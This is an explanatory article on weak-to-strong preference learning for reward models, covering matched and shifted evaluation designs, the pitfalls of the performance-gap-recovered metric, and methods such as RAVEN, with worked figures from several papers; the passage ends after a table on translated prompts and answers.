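# How to test weak-to-strong preference learning on new preference data, and what matched benchmarks hide

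## What is weak-to-strong preference learning, and how is it usually tested?

Weak-to-strong preference learning trains a strong language model to judge which of two answers is better, using only a weaker model's judgements. AI safety researchers study it as a small-scale analogue of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They usually test it on a single dataset of answer comparisons, training on one part and measuring accuracy on another.

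### Why researchers use pairs of models

Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the behaviour they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. The OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether that code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

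Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully judge. The field is still mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that no frontier AI laboratory has been documented using such a method in production.

The problem is hard to study directly, because if nobody can judge the strong system's work, nobody can check whether the supervision succeeded. Researchers can avoid this with "sandwiching", in which people supervise a model on a task that is too hard for them but that experts can grade afterwards. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people answer hard questions by talking to a language model, and found that this simple strategy worked imperfectly but surprisingly well.

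Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model and had it supervise a large one, which stands for the system that a human cannot fully judge. The researchers have the correct labels, but they withhold them from the large model during training and use them to grade it at the end. Experiments are quick because they need no human participants, and the setup works with any pair of models and any task that has labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still uses it, with a chat model of half a billion parameters supervising a base model of four billion.

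Burns and colleagues argue that the large model can outperform its supervisor because a strong pretrained model already represents most of what the task requires. The labels then only have to indicate which of its existing abilities to use, rather than teach it a new skill. The worry is that the strong model will instead learn to predict what the weak one would have said, including its mistakes.

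### Preference data and reward models

A preference dataset is a list of comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. For example, if the prompt asks how to remove a wine stain from a shirt, the preferred answer might give workable steps and the rejected one might suggest buying a new shirt. The dataset's original labels for which answer is preferred are called gold labels. Researchers treat them as correct in experiments, although they record the judgement of particular annotators under particular instructions, and in some datasets the annotator is a language model.

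A reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. To turn two such scores into a prediction, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the reward model scores the stain-removal steps at 2.0 and the new shirt at 0.8, the difference is 1.2. Since $\sigma(1.2) \approx 0.77$, the model gives a 77% probability that the first answer is preferred. Scores of 12.0 and 10.8 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training on gold labels minimises $-\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)$, averaged over the dataset. For this pair, the loss is 0.26 if the gold label marks the first answer as preferred and 1.46 if it marks the second.

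Reward models are usually measured by pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, and the practical maximum is often well below 100%. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained on gold labels, reached between 72.5% and 91.1% on held-out pairs, depending on which of six datasets it had trained on. Accuracy ignores margins, so a pair scored 5.01 to 5.00 counts as much as one scored 9 to 1. It also measures only the reward model, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites evidence that more accurate reward models do not necessarily produce better language models after RLHF.

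### The matched procedure

The standard experiment involves three models. The teacher is the weak model, the student is the strong model that learns from it, and the source-gold model is a second copy of the strong model that gets the gold labels (Burns and colleagues call its score the "strong ceiling"). Le and colleagues ran the experiment on, among others, HelpSteer3, a dataset of human-annotated comparisons. It goes like this:

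1. Split the training data into two equal halves. For HelpSteer3 each half has 8,854 pairs, and a separate test set has 915.
2. Train the teacher, here a Llama model with one billion parameters, on the gold labels of the first half.
3. Run the teacher on the second half and record its Bradley–Terry probability for each pair. These probabilities are the soft labels.
4. Train the student, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, on the second half with the soft labels only.
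5. Train the source-gold model from the same eight-billion-parameter starting point, on gold labels.
6. Measure the pairwise accuracy of all three on the test set.

The first step splits the data so that the teacher does not label the pairs it was trained on. If it did, it could repeat some gold labels it had memorised, and the student would receive better supervision than the teacher can give on new pairs.

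In the fourth step the student sees two answers, $y^a$ and $y^b$, without knowing which one the annotators preferred. Write $q_i$ for the teacher's probability that $y^a$ is better in pair $i$, and $p_i$ for the student's. The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,q_i \log p_i + (1-q_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

A soft label records which answer the teacher prefers and how confident the teacher is. Some studies discard the confidence. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), for example, whichever answer the teacher scores higher becomes the chosen one.

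For each pair, this loss is smallest when $p_i = q_i$, that is, when the student's probability matches the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's probability is 0.6. A student that also outputs 0.6 has a loss of 0.67, while a student that outputs 0.9 has a loss of 0.98, even if $y^a$ really is much better. The objective therefore penalises the student for departing from the teacher even when the student is more accurate. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should produce perfect imitation and no gain. Any gain depends on the student fitting its labels imperfectly.

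How much a student improves on its teacher depends on the kind of errors in the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions by training linear classifiers on a language model's internal features. When they built the teacher so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly, the student hardly improved on it. When they instead flipped gold labels at random, at the same overall error rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels. Random errors cancel out over many examples, but the student learns systematic errors as if they were part of the task.

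To summarise the three accuracies in one number, Burns and colleagues introduced the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{source-gold} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 66% and the source-gold model 80%, the student has gained 6 points out of a possible 20, and PGR is 0.3. PGR is 0 when the student only equals its teacher and 1 when it matches the source-gold model. On HelpSteer3, Le and colleagues measured 74.03% for the teacher, 75.74% for the student and 79.34% for the source-gold model, averaged over three runs. That gives a PGR of 0.32, but the ratio alone does not show that the gain was only 1.71 points, or about sixteen of the 915 test pairs.

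### The first results, and how far they carry

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested them on 22 language classification tasks, a set of chess puzzles, and the private comparison data that OpenAI had used to train reward models for ChatGPT. Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. On the language tasks they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On reward modelling they usually recovered about 10%, and almost never more than 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size.

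The remedies also helped some tasks more than others. On language tasks, an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between teacher and student. For reward models, it helped to train the student first on the text of the prompts and answers, ignoring which answer had won. This added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR. Burns and colleagues reached 30–40% by also stopping training when gold accuracy peaked, but they acknowledge that this is cheating because it uses the labels the student is supposed to do without.

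They did not explain the poor reward-modelling result, which may tell us less about preferences in general than it seems to, because results vary just as much among language tasks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used the small model GPT-2 to teach a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Plain training on weak labels recovered 46% of the gap on one set of science questions and only 4% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

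Some later preference results also look better than the 2023 ones. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compares strong models trained on a weak model's labels with strong models trained on human labels, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For both model pairs, training on weak labels gave slightly higher gold reward accuracy (65.9 vs. 64.4 and 63.2 vs. 61.8). These scores are not PGRs, so they cannot be compared with the 10%. More generally, *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports gains in language understanding, reward modelling and reasoning, with weak supervision typically recovering only part of the gap.

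A small model also differs from the person it stands in for. Burns and colleagues listed several differences, two of which probably make the results look better than they should.

The first concerns imitation. Future models will have learned a lot about how people think and write, so they may easily predict a human rater's labels. Today's students have had no comparable training in predicting small models, which makes the teacher's errors harder to copy. When Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the teacher's label to every prompt in their language tasks, average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

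The second is leakage from pretraining. The strong models had been trained on large amounts of human text, some of it probably containing the very skills under test, whereas a system that exceeds human ability may have knowledge that nobody wrote down. The evidence here is more reassuring. Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with image models that had seen no labels in pretraining. The teacher, an older network called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of images correctly. The better of two students reached 64.2%, and the same student model trained on gold labels reached 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 0.42.

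They also warned that small models may make different mistakes from people. This is perhaps the most serious of the three warnings, because the structure of the errors mattered so much in their own experiments. An experiment that uses only models as teachers cannot settle the question.

### What a matched test can establish

Testing on held-out pairs from the training dataset is called matched, or in-distribution, evaluation. With enough test pairs, it can show that a student reliably beats its teacher. Such a student has learned some of the annotators' preferences that the teacher's labels got wrong, and can apply them to pairs it has never seen. The source-gold model adds an estimate of how much the student would have gained from better labels on that dataset. This may be enough for a researcher comparing two training methods on one kind of data.

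Testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset cannot establish which rule the student learned, because the teacher's half, the student's half and the test set share their sources of prompts, styles of answer and annotators' habits. Suppose the annotators of one dataset preferred the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A model that always picked the longer answer would score 60% on the held-out pairs, ten points above chance, but only 40% on a second dataset where the annotators preferred the shorter answer in 60% of pairs. Le and colleagues argue that held-out source data can show that a student learned the source dataset's preferences, but only data from elsewhere can show whether those preferences stay useful when the prompts, the style of the answers or the quirks of the dataset change.

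That second question is the more pressing one for scalable oversight. People can only label behaviour they can judge, but they want a reward model largely for behaviour they can't. The labelled examples therefore differ from the cases that matter, and Burns and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to predict generalisation from one to the other. A matched test, however, draws its training and test examples from the same dataset.

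## What can the standard score, performance gap recovered, conceal?

PGR divides the student's gain, $S-T$, by the gap, $C-T$, where $T$, $S$ and $C$ are the accuracies of the teacher, the student and the source-gold model. The ratio is stable when the gap is wide, as in the image experiment of Burns and colleagues, where the gap was 18.3 points for the better student. On preference data, the gap can be tiny. Le and colleagues also ran the matched procedure with Alibaba's Qwen models, using a teacher of 1.7 billion parameters and a student of eight billion, and the gap averaged only 1.3 points across their six datasets. With a denominator that small, PGR can depend more on the gap than on the student.

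### A gap of one test pair

PKU-SafeRLHF is a dataset of comparisons between safer and less safe answers. On its test set, the Qwen teacher scored 87.97% and the source-gold model scored 88.05%, a gap of 0.08 points. A naive student, which learns from the teacher's soft labels with no further technique, scored 88.79%. It gained 0.82 points over the teacher, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.82 divided by 0.08, or 1,025%.

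Of the 1,222 pairs in the test set, the teacher ranked about 1,075 correctly, the source-gold model 1,076 and the student 1,085. If the source-gold model had ranked one more pair correctly, the student's PGR would have been 500%. With one fewer, PGR would have been undefined because its denominator would be zero, and with two fewer it would have been −1,000%. In every case, the student ranked ten more pairs correctly than its teacher.

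The Llama student gained 4.91 points on the same dataset, six times as much as the Qwen student. The Llama gap was 3.36 points, so the Llama student's PGR was 146%. Ranking the two students by PGR would still put the Qwen student far ahead.

Small gaps also magnify losses. The naive Qwen student fell 3.06 points below its teacher on HelpSteer3, and 0.41 points below on UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset with labels derived from GPT-4's ratings. The first loss is 28 test pairs out of 915 and the second is seven out of 1,728, yet the PGRs are nearly the same, at −87.7% and −89.1%. Le and colleagues warn that PGR can be a very large negative number when the gap is small, and say they report it for comparability with earlier work. The warning should also cover positive values, which reach about 4,200% in the same results.

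### When the teacher beats the source-gold model

The definition does not guarantee that $C$ is larger than $T$. That assumption is especially doubtful on a target dataset, because the source-gold model has learned the preferences of a different set of annotators.

Le and colleagues trained Qwen models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The teacher scored 59.43% and the source-gold model 58.40%, a gap of −1.03 points. Of their four students, one was naive and one had the extra loss term for confidence. A third used SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons for and against each answer and the weak model makes the final choice. The fourth used their own method, ANCHOR, which penalises the student when its internal representations drift far from those of the pretrained model. They reported PGR only on source datasets, so the last column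 is calculated here from their accuracies.

| Student | Accuracy (%) | Gain over teacher (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 67.63 | +8.20 | −796% |
| Naive | 59.39 | −0.04 | +4% |
| Confidence term | 57.85 | −1.58 | +153% |
| ANCHOR | 56.82 | −2.61 | +253% |

PGR ranks the four students in exactly the wrong order. The ANCHOR student is worse than both the teacher and the source-gold model, but a negative gain divided by a negative gap gives a positive score. The SEAM student is the only one that beat the teacher, and it gets a large negative score. (It had other problems, including a fall of 11.59 points below the teacher on HelpSteer3 itself.)

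Of their 24 combinations of model family, source dataset and target dataset, only this one has a negative gap. In one other, where Qwen models were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on RAIL, the teacher and the source-gold model both scored 81.50%. The naive student gained 1.85 points there, but it has no PGR because the gap is zero.

Reversals also occur in matched tests. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) used Mistral-7B to teach Llama3-8B. On HellaSwag, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, the teacher scored 89.4% and the strong model trained on gold labels scored 89.1%. Guo and Yang called PGR invalid in this case and left the cells blank, which seems right. PGR would have been about −200% for their best student, which scored 90.0% and beat both reference models, and more than +900% for the naive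 student, which scored 86.6%.

A reversal can also reflect a real difference rather than chance variation between close scores. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a strong model that starts from random weights and trains on correct labels. When the data have very many dimensions, the initial signal is too faint for training to amplify above the noise, and the model learns nothing useful. A teacher with a fixed correlation with the truth, even if modest, then outperforms the strong model that was supposed to be the ceiling. Preference experiments start from pretrained models, so the result does not apply to them directly, but it shows that gold labels alone don't guarantee that the source-gold model will outperform the teacher.

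The problem matters most for researchers who use PGR to study distribution shift. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* computes PGR on target data, in experiments where the teacher and student learn from different distributions. In 11 of 19 tests with corrupted images, the student did worse than its teacher. PGR would correctly be negative for such a failure if the gap was positive, but if the gap was negative too, PGR would be positive and the failure would look like a success.

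### Why a score can pass 100%

The strong ceiling is in practice the accuracy of one model after one training procedure, although Burns and colleagues describe it intuitively as "everything the strong model knows". The naive student beat this ceiling in five of the twelve matched tests that Le and colleagues ran. Small gaps explain some of the extreme recovery percentages, but not why the student scored higher than the ceiling. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Llama student scored 90.83% against 89.28% for the source-gold model, a lead of about nineteen pairs.

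One possible reason is that soft labels carry more information than gold ones. When annotators nearly split over two answers, the gold label still marks one as better, whereas a teacher can give the pair a probability of 0.55. Whatever the cause, a student with a PGR of 100% may still have more to learn.

PGR also depends on how well the researchers trained the source-gold model. With a teacher at 60%, a student at 66% and a source-gold model at 80%, PGR is 30%. If the source-gold model is badly trained and reaches only 72%, PGR rises to 50%, although the student hasn't changed. Burns and colleagues encountered this problem when they added a first step to their reward-model students' training, using the text of prompts and answers. The step also improved models trained with gold labels, so they added it to the source-gold model's training before computing PGR. Comparing the students with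 the old source-gold model would have overstated the method's benefit.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) applies the same ratio to reasoning. The student is a strong model that learns from a weak model's worked solutions, and the reference is the same strong model after reinforcement learning. The paper explicitly allows the student to exceed the reference, so "ceiling" is the wrong word for the reference, but the ratio is still sensible as a comparison between two ways of training a model.

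### Averages and comparisons

The naive Qwen students' six matched PGRs are −87.7%, 173.1%, −89.1%, 160.9%, 1,025% and −19.1%. Their mean is about 194%, but the mean raw gain is −0.2 points, so on average the students did slightly worse than their teachers. For the Llama students, the mean PGR is 88% and the mean gain is 2.6 points. Averaging PGR therefore ranks Qwen above Llama, even though the Llama students gained more over their teachers.

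Burns and colleagues took medians across their 22 language tasks, which limits the effect of a single extreme value. A median would still be misleading for the Qwen results. Their median PGR is 71%, but their median gain is 0.02 points, because the students mostly succeeded on datasets with small gaps. Dividing the total gain by the total gap is safer. This weights each dataset by its gap, so PKU-SafeRLHF can no longer dominate the Qwen figure. The result is −16% for Qwen and 84% for Llama.

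Comparing PGR across teachers is also risky, because changing the teacher changes both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and the source-gold model 80%. PGR is then 50%. If the teacher scores 65% instead, PGR falls to 33%, even though the student is just as accurate. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports PGR for several weak models but concludes that the variation between them does not provide "meaningful insights".

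*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) trains a student on the labels of several teachers, computes PGR against each teacher and averages the results. Two students trained this way have the same accuracy, 83.1%, but PGRs of 0.66 and 0.63. The first had three teachers and the second had five, so their PGRs are averages over different sets of performance gaps.

Students with the same PGR can also have very different accuracy. In Guo and Yang's results, one student answered 81.6% of a set of ethics questions correctly and another solved 6.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, but both had a PGR of about 0.24. The less accurate student can even have the higher PGR. In the AlexNet experiment, a student with 60.7% accuracy had a PGR of 57.8%, while a student with 64.2% accuracy, which would have gained much more from gold labels, had a PGR of 41.5%.

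### What PGR gets right

That last result fits what Burns and colleagues wanted to measure, which was how much of a strong model's ability weak labels can bring out. The more accurate image model did leave more of its ability unused, but someone choosing a model to deploy would still want the one with 64.2% accuracy.

Raw gains don't show how much better labels would have helped. The naive Llama student gained nearly the same amount on both datasets, 1.71 points on HelpSteer3 and 1.74 on UltraFeedback. But the source-gold model was 5.31 points above the teacher on HelpSteer3 and only 2.37 above it on UltraFeedback. The PGRs, 32% and 73%, correctly indicate that better labels would have helped much more on HelpSteer3.

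Differences in headroom distort raw gains in other research too. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound (2026)* examines whether training models on their own answers helps weak skills more than strong ones. A skill that starts lower gains more points for the same effort, so comparing points gained would favour the weak skill from the outset.

A common scale also lets readers compare studies, even when the tasks range from ethics questions to mathematics. Lang and colleagues and Guo and Yang all follow the same three training steps and use the same formula as Burns and colleagues. Comparing their results is valid only if the gaps are wide and positive and the source-gold models are comparably well trained.

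### What to report with it

The simplest remedy is to publish all three accuracies, from which a reader can recompute everything else. Every worked example from Le and colleagues above was possible only because they published all three. The next simplest is to report the raw gain, $S-T$, which is called weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG) on the source dataset. It has no denominator, so it cannot become extremely large or change sign just because the source-gold model does badly.

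Researchers who still want to use PGR can report it only when the gap exceeds a set minimum. A change of $\delta$ points in the student's accuracy changes PGR by $\delta/(C-T)$. For a half-point change to move PGR by no more than ten percentage points, the gap must be at least five points. Only one of the twelve matched tests by Le and colleagues, Llama on HelpSteer3, would qualify. Allowing a movement of twenty percentage points lowers the minimum to 2.5 points, and half of the tests qualify. Researchers need to fix the threshold before the results are in, and should still report the raw gains for the excluded datasets, so that the rule doesn't become a way to drop inconvenient results.

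Another option, used in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, is to divide each gain by the headroom, which is the distance from the starting score to 100%. On this measure, the naive Llama student on HelpSteer3 closed 6.6% of its headroom and the naive Qwen student on PKU-SafeRLHF closed 6.8%, while their PGRs were 32% and 1,025%. However, no reward model can reach 100% on pairs where the annotators disagree, so this measure overstates the room for improvement, and by different amounts on different datasets.

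None of these measures shows whether the weak teacher was worth using in the first place. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, address this with the outperforming ratio (OPR). They take the gold labels that trained the teacher and train the strong model on them directly. This strong baseline is a more realistic rival than their ceiling model, which also gets gold labels for all the student's examples. Then

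$$\text{OPR} = \frac{\text{excess risk of the strong baseline}}{\text{excess risk of the student}},$$

where excess risk is the average squared error against the true values, without the noise in the labels. Above 1, the student beats the baseline. Below 1, it would have been better, and cheaper, to skip the teacher and give its gold labels to the strong model.

PGR can be positive while OPR is below 1. Dong and colleagues showed this in a simulated regression task where they controlled how much the teacher's and student's internal features overlapped. With little overlap, the student beat both its teacher and the strong baseline, given a moderate number of gold labels and enough weak ones. As the number of gold labels increased, the baseline overtook the student. With high overlap, the student still beat its teacher but did not beat the baseline.

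For preference data, a rough version of OPR can use error rates in place of excess risk. Le and colleagues did not report a strong baseline of this kind, but their source-gold model is a fair substitute if it learned from only half of the training data, as the teacher did. The ratio is then 0.85 for the naive Llama student on HelpSteer3 (20.66% errors for the source-gold model against 24.26% for the student) and 1.07 for the naive Qwen student on PKU-SafeRLHF. The Llama student has a respectable PGR of 32%, but a developer with those gold labels would have got fewer errors by training the strong model on them directly.

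That advice depends on gold labels being available. In the situation weak-to-strong experiments are meant to model, people can supply only weak labels, so there is no strong baseline with better ones. An OPR below 1 is therefore a good reason not to use a weak teacher in an ordinary training project, but it is limited evidence about whether weak supervision could work where there is no alternative.

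## Where can the data shift, and which shifts should a model survive?

A matched evaluation takes the teacher's training data, the student's training data and the test pairs from one dataset. To study a shift, researchers must choose where in this sequence to switch to other data and how that data should differ. These choices affect what a bad result means, because some shifts leave the right answer unchanged and others reverse it.

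### Before labelling or after training

Call two datasets A and B. The matched procedure and the two simplest shifted ones are:

| Procedure | Teacher learns from | Teacher labels, and student learns from | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched (A → A → A) | A | A | A |
| Shift before labelling (A → B → B) | A | B | B |
| Shift after training (A → A → B) | A | A | B |

A shift before labelling is like asking a supervisor to judge unfamiliar work. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* gives the example of a radiologist who is used to one type of scan and misreads images from a different machine. People overseeing an AI system would be in the same position if it started doing work they had never learned to check. Their labels would get worse, and the student would have only those labels to learn from.

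In a shift after training, the teacher labels familiar data, so its labels are as good as in a matched test. Suppose a company collects judgements on short programs, which its reviewers can check, and then uses the reward model to score long programs, which they can't. The student has to apply what it learned from the short programs to the long ones. Le and colleagues use the strictest form of this design, with no target examples at any stage before the test.

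The problems in the two designs need different remedies. If the labels are wrong, better teachers or a better way of combining several teachers may help. If the labels are good and the student still fails on B, the developer has to change how the student learns or what it learns from. A real project could face both problems at once (A → B → C), and its final accuracy would not show which one caused the errors.

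### When the teacher labels unfamiliar data

The clearest failures are in the corrupted-image tests from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. AlexNet learned from clean photographs, then labelled photographs with blur, fog, noise or other damage from ImageNet-C to train a stronger network. The stronger network did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 kinds of damage. When all the photographs were clean, it recovered 74% of the performance gap.

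The count of 11 comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. The student did worse than its teacher on six kinds of damage when the teacher was the standard AlexNet, and on 14 when the researchers had retrained the teacher's final layer. The strong model trained on gold labels beat the teacher by at least 12 points in every case, so these negative PGRs reflect real losses.

The losses never exceed two points, but the lack of any gain is more serious. On impulse noise, which scatters random bright and dark pixels over the picture, the teacher's accuracy fell to about 4%. The strong model could learn to recognise many of these pictures, since it reached 37–38% with gold labels, but it stayed just below 4% with the teacher's labels.

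A much milder shift can also remove the gain. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) let A and B contain the same two groups in different proportions. In their standard example, most pictures show cows in pastures or camels in deserts, and the minority group has the backgrounds swapped. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority's share of the teacher's gold-labelled data, and $\eta_u$ its share of the data that the teacher labels. The test set is half minority and half majority.

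They analysed this as a regression problem in which the student has plenty of weak labels. If the student's internal representation of the background has nothing in common with the teacher's, its gain is proportional to

$$k + m\left[\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\eta_\ell\right)^2 - \left(\eta_u-\eta_\ell\right)^2\right].$$

Here $k$ is the number of background features that the teacher mixes into its predictions, and $m$ measures how far apart the two groups are on those features. Suppose $k=1$, $m=20$ and $\eta_\ell=0.4$. If the teacher labels data with the same mixture of the two groups, the expression is $1+20(0.01-0)=1.2$, and the student beats its teacher. If only a tenth of the data it labels comes from the minority group, the expression is $1+20(0.01-0.09)=-0.6$, so the student is worse than its teacher, and more labels will not help.

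The reason is that the teacher's errors depend on the background and are smallest, on average, for the mixture it learned from. A student that ignores the background learns the teacher's average error over the data the teacher labelled. This error grows with the distance between the mixture the teacher learned from and the mixture it labelled.

The effect also appears when a developer tries to improve the data. Liu and colleagues tested four image benchmarks, including one of birds on land and water. When the teacher had learned from data with very few minority examples, the student gained most over the teacher if its own data was just as unbalanced, and gained less as the researchers balanced it. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about recovered some of the loss, improving accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

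### Choosing among several teachers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* proposes a method called RAVEN, which relies on having several teachers. Teachers that perform about equally well on familiar data can differ a lot on unfamiliar data, so it helps to know which to trust. RAVEN tries to find out without gold labels:

1. Train several teachers on A, starting each from a different random seed.
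2. Have them all label B, and train the student first on the examples where they agree, giving every teacher equal weight.
3. Train the student on all of B. At each step, adjust the student to match the teachers' weighted average, then adjust the weights to reduce the same loss.

The last step favours teachers that agree with the student. Suppose the student gives a picture an 80% probability of showing a heron and a 20% probability of showing a stork. A teacher that is certain of the heron contributes a loss of $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$, and one that is certain of the stork contributes $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. Shifting weight to the first teacher therefore reduces the total loss, whichever bird the picture shows.

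At this stage the student mostly reflects the teachers' consensus, so RAVEN gives more weight to teachers that are closer to that consensus. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that the consensus resembles the best teacher. This seems to have held in its image experiments, where the best teacher usually received the most weight. On photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period, naive students averaged 46.8%, barely above their teachers' 45.6%. RAVEN with three teachers reached 52.0%, a clear improvement but still far below the strong model's average of about 84% with gold labels.

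However, if most of the teachers share an error, RAVEN will give that error more weight. Human supervisors with the same training may well share blind spots. The paper acknowledges that random seeds may not capture the diversity of human annotators, but RAVEN also had the best average accuracy when the teachers differed in architecture or training data.

The preference results are harder to interpret. In the main test, small Qwen teacher models learned from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and then labelled pairs from its harmlessness part. A Qwen student with seven billion parameters was trained on these labels by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable without using a separate reward model. GPT-4o judged whether the student's answers were more harmless than baseline answers. The table gives the win rates, along with those for teachers trained on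 harmlessness data.

| Method | With shift (%) | Without shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, one teacher | 61.38 | 61.49 |
| Three teachers, equal weights | 62.73 | 61.43 |
| RAVEN, three teachers | 64.04 | 63.60 |

For the naive student, PGR was 21.79% with the shift and 23.32% without it. The difference comes from 0.11 points of win rate, or about one comparison in a thousand. But the student had three times as much training data in the shifted setting, which could have hidden harm from the shift. The two methods with three teachers even did better with the shift, which is hard to explain except by the extra data. The experiment can't show how much the shift hurt performance, because that would require the same number of pairs in both settings.

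It also doesn't show how much the shift hurt the teacher, because the paper lists the same teacher win rate (59.82%) for both settings. In another test, teachers were trained on comparisons of summaries and then labelled pairs chosen for human-like conversation. The naive student recovered 40.63% of the gap, but the test had no unshifted version for comparison.

The move from helpfulness to harmlessness also differs from the image experiments because it can change the correct label. A photograph of a heron should still be labelled a heron after it is blurred. But when a user asks how to pick a lock, the more helpful answer may be the less harmless one, and a teacher that has learned to recognise helpfulness would then label the wrong answer as preferred.

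### Prompts, answers and labelling policies

A preference dataset is the product of three things: someone chose the prompts, someone or something wrote the answers, and annotators decided which answer was better. If $z$ records their decision, the probability of a labelled pair is

$$P(x,y^a,y^b,z)=P(x)\,P(y^a,y^b\mid x)\,P(z\mid x,y^a,y^b).$$

Any of the three factors can change between datasets. The last, the labelling policy, includes the annotators' instructions and their own tastes.

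In a hypothetical source dataset of cooking questions, annotators had to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones and, when both answers were correct, the shorter one.

**The prompts can change.** The target dataset's prompts are about bicycle repair, but the annotators follow the same instructions. One answer explains how to put a slipped chain back on, and the other describes how to change a tyre. The first is better for the same reason as before.

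**The answers can change.** The questions are still about cooking, but a newer model has written the answers, with headings and a cheerful opening line. When the question is how long to boil an egg, one answer gives eight minutes and the other gives forty. The eight-minute answer is still better, although neither looks like anything in the source dataset.

**A change of policy.** The question is again how long to boil an egg. One answer is "Eight minutes," and the other says the same and adds a paragraph on egg size and altitude. The source annotators prefer the short answer, but the target annotators prefer the long one because their instructions favour thoroughness.

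A model that had learned the source annotators' rule would handle the first two changes. If it fails, it has either learned some other rule or doesn't know enough about bicycles to apply the right one. Both are weaknesses in the model, although the developer may be partly responsible. For example, if every correct answer in the source dataset also used metric units, the model could not learn from the labels whether correctness or metric units mattered.

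No model can handle the third change. To satisfy both groups of annotators, it would have to score the short answer above the long one and the long one above the short one. More generally, suppose both groups label the same pairs and disagree on a share $c$ of them. A scorer can satisfy both groups on the remaining $1-c$, but only one group on each disputed pair. Its two accuracies therefore satisfy

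$$\text{acc}_{\text{source}}+\text{acc}_{\text{target}}\le 2(1-c)+c=2-c.$$

If the source and target annotators disagree on 20% of pairs, a model that always agrees with the source annotators will score 80% on the target annotators' labels. This 20-point drop looks just like brittleness, even though the model is still applying the preferences it learned.

Some definitions of shift don't capture this distinction. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* defines a shift by how much a model's average loss rises from one dataset to the other. By that definition, the bicycle questions and the reversed instructions could be shifts of the same size.

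The conflict disappears if the prompt states the policy, because a reward model scores an answer together with its prompt. It can rank the short answer first when the user asks for brevity and the long one first when the user asks for an explanation. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, tests this ability by taking four answers in different styles and having a language model write a separate prompt to suit each one. For example, it pairs a terse, formal definition of armed robbery with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, scored about 70% on average across chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Reward models therefore often fail to apply a policy even when the prompt states it.

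We can reasonably expect a reward model to survive changes in prompts and answers, and changes in policy that the prompt makes clear. A hidden change in policy is a problem with the choice of training data, which a better learning method can't solve.

### Experiments that change one thing at a time

The early controlled studies used models trained on gold labels, without a weak teacher. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues took a reward model that compares summaries of English texts and translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German, keeping the original labels (*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, 2023).

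| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 |

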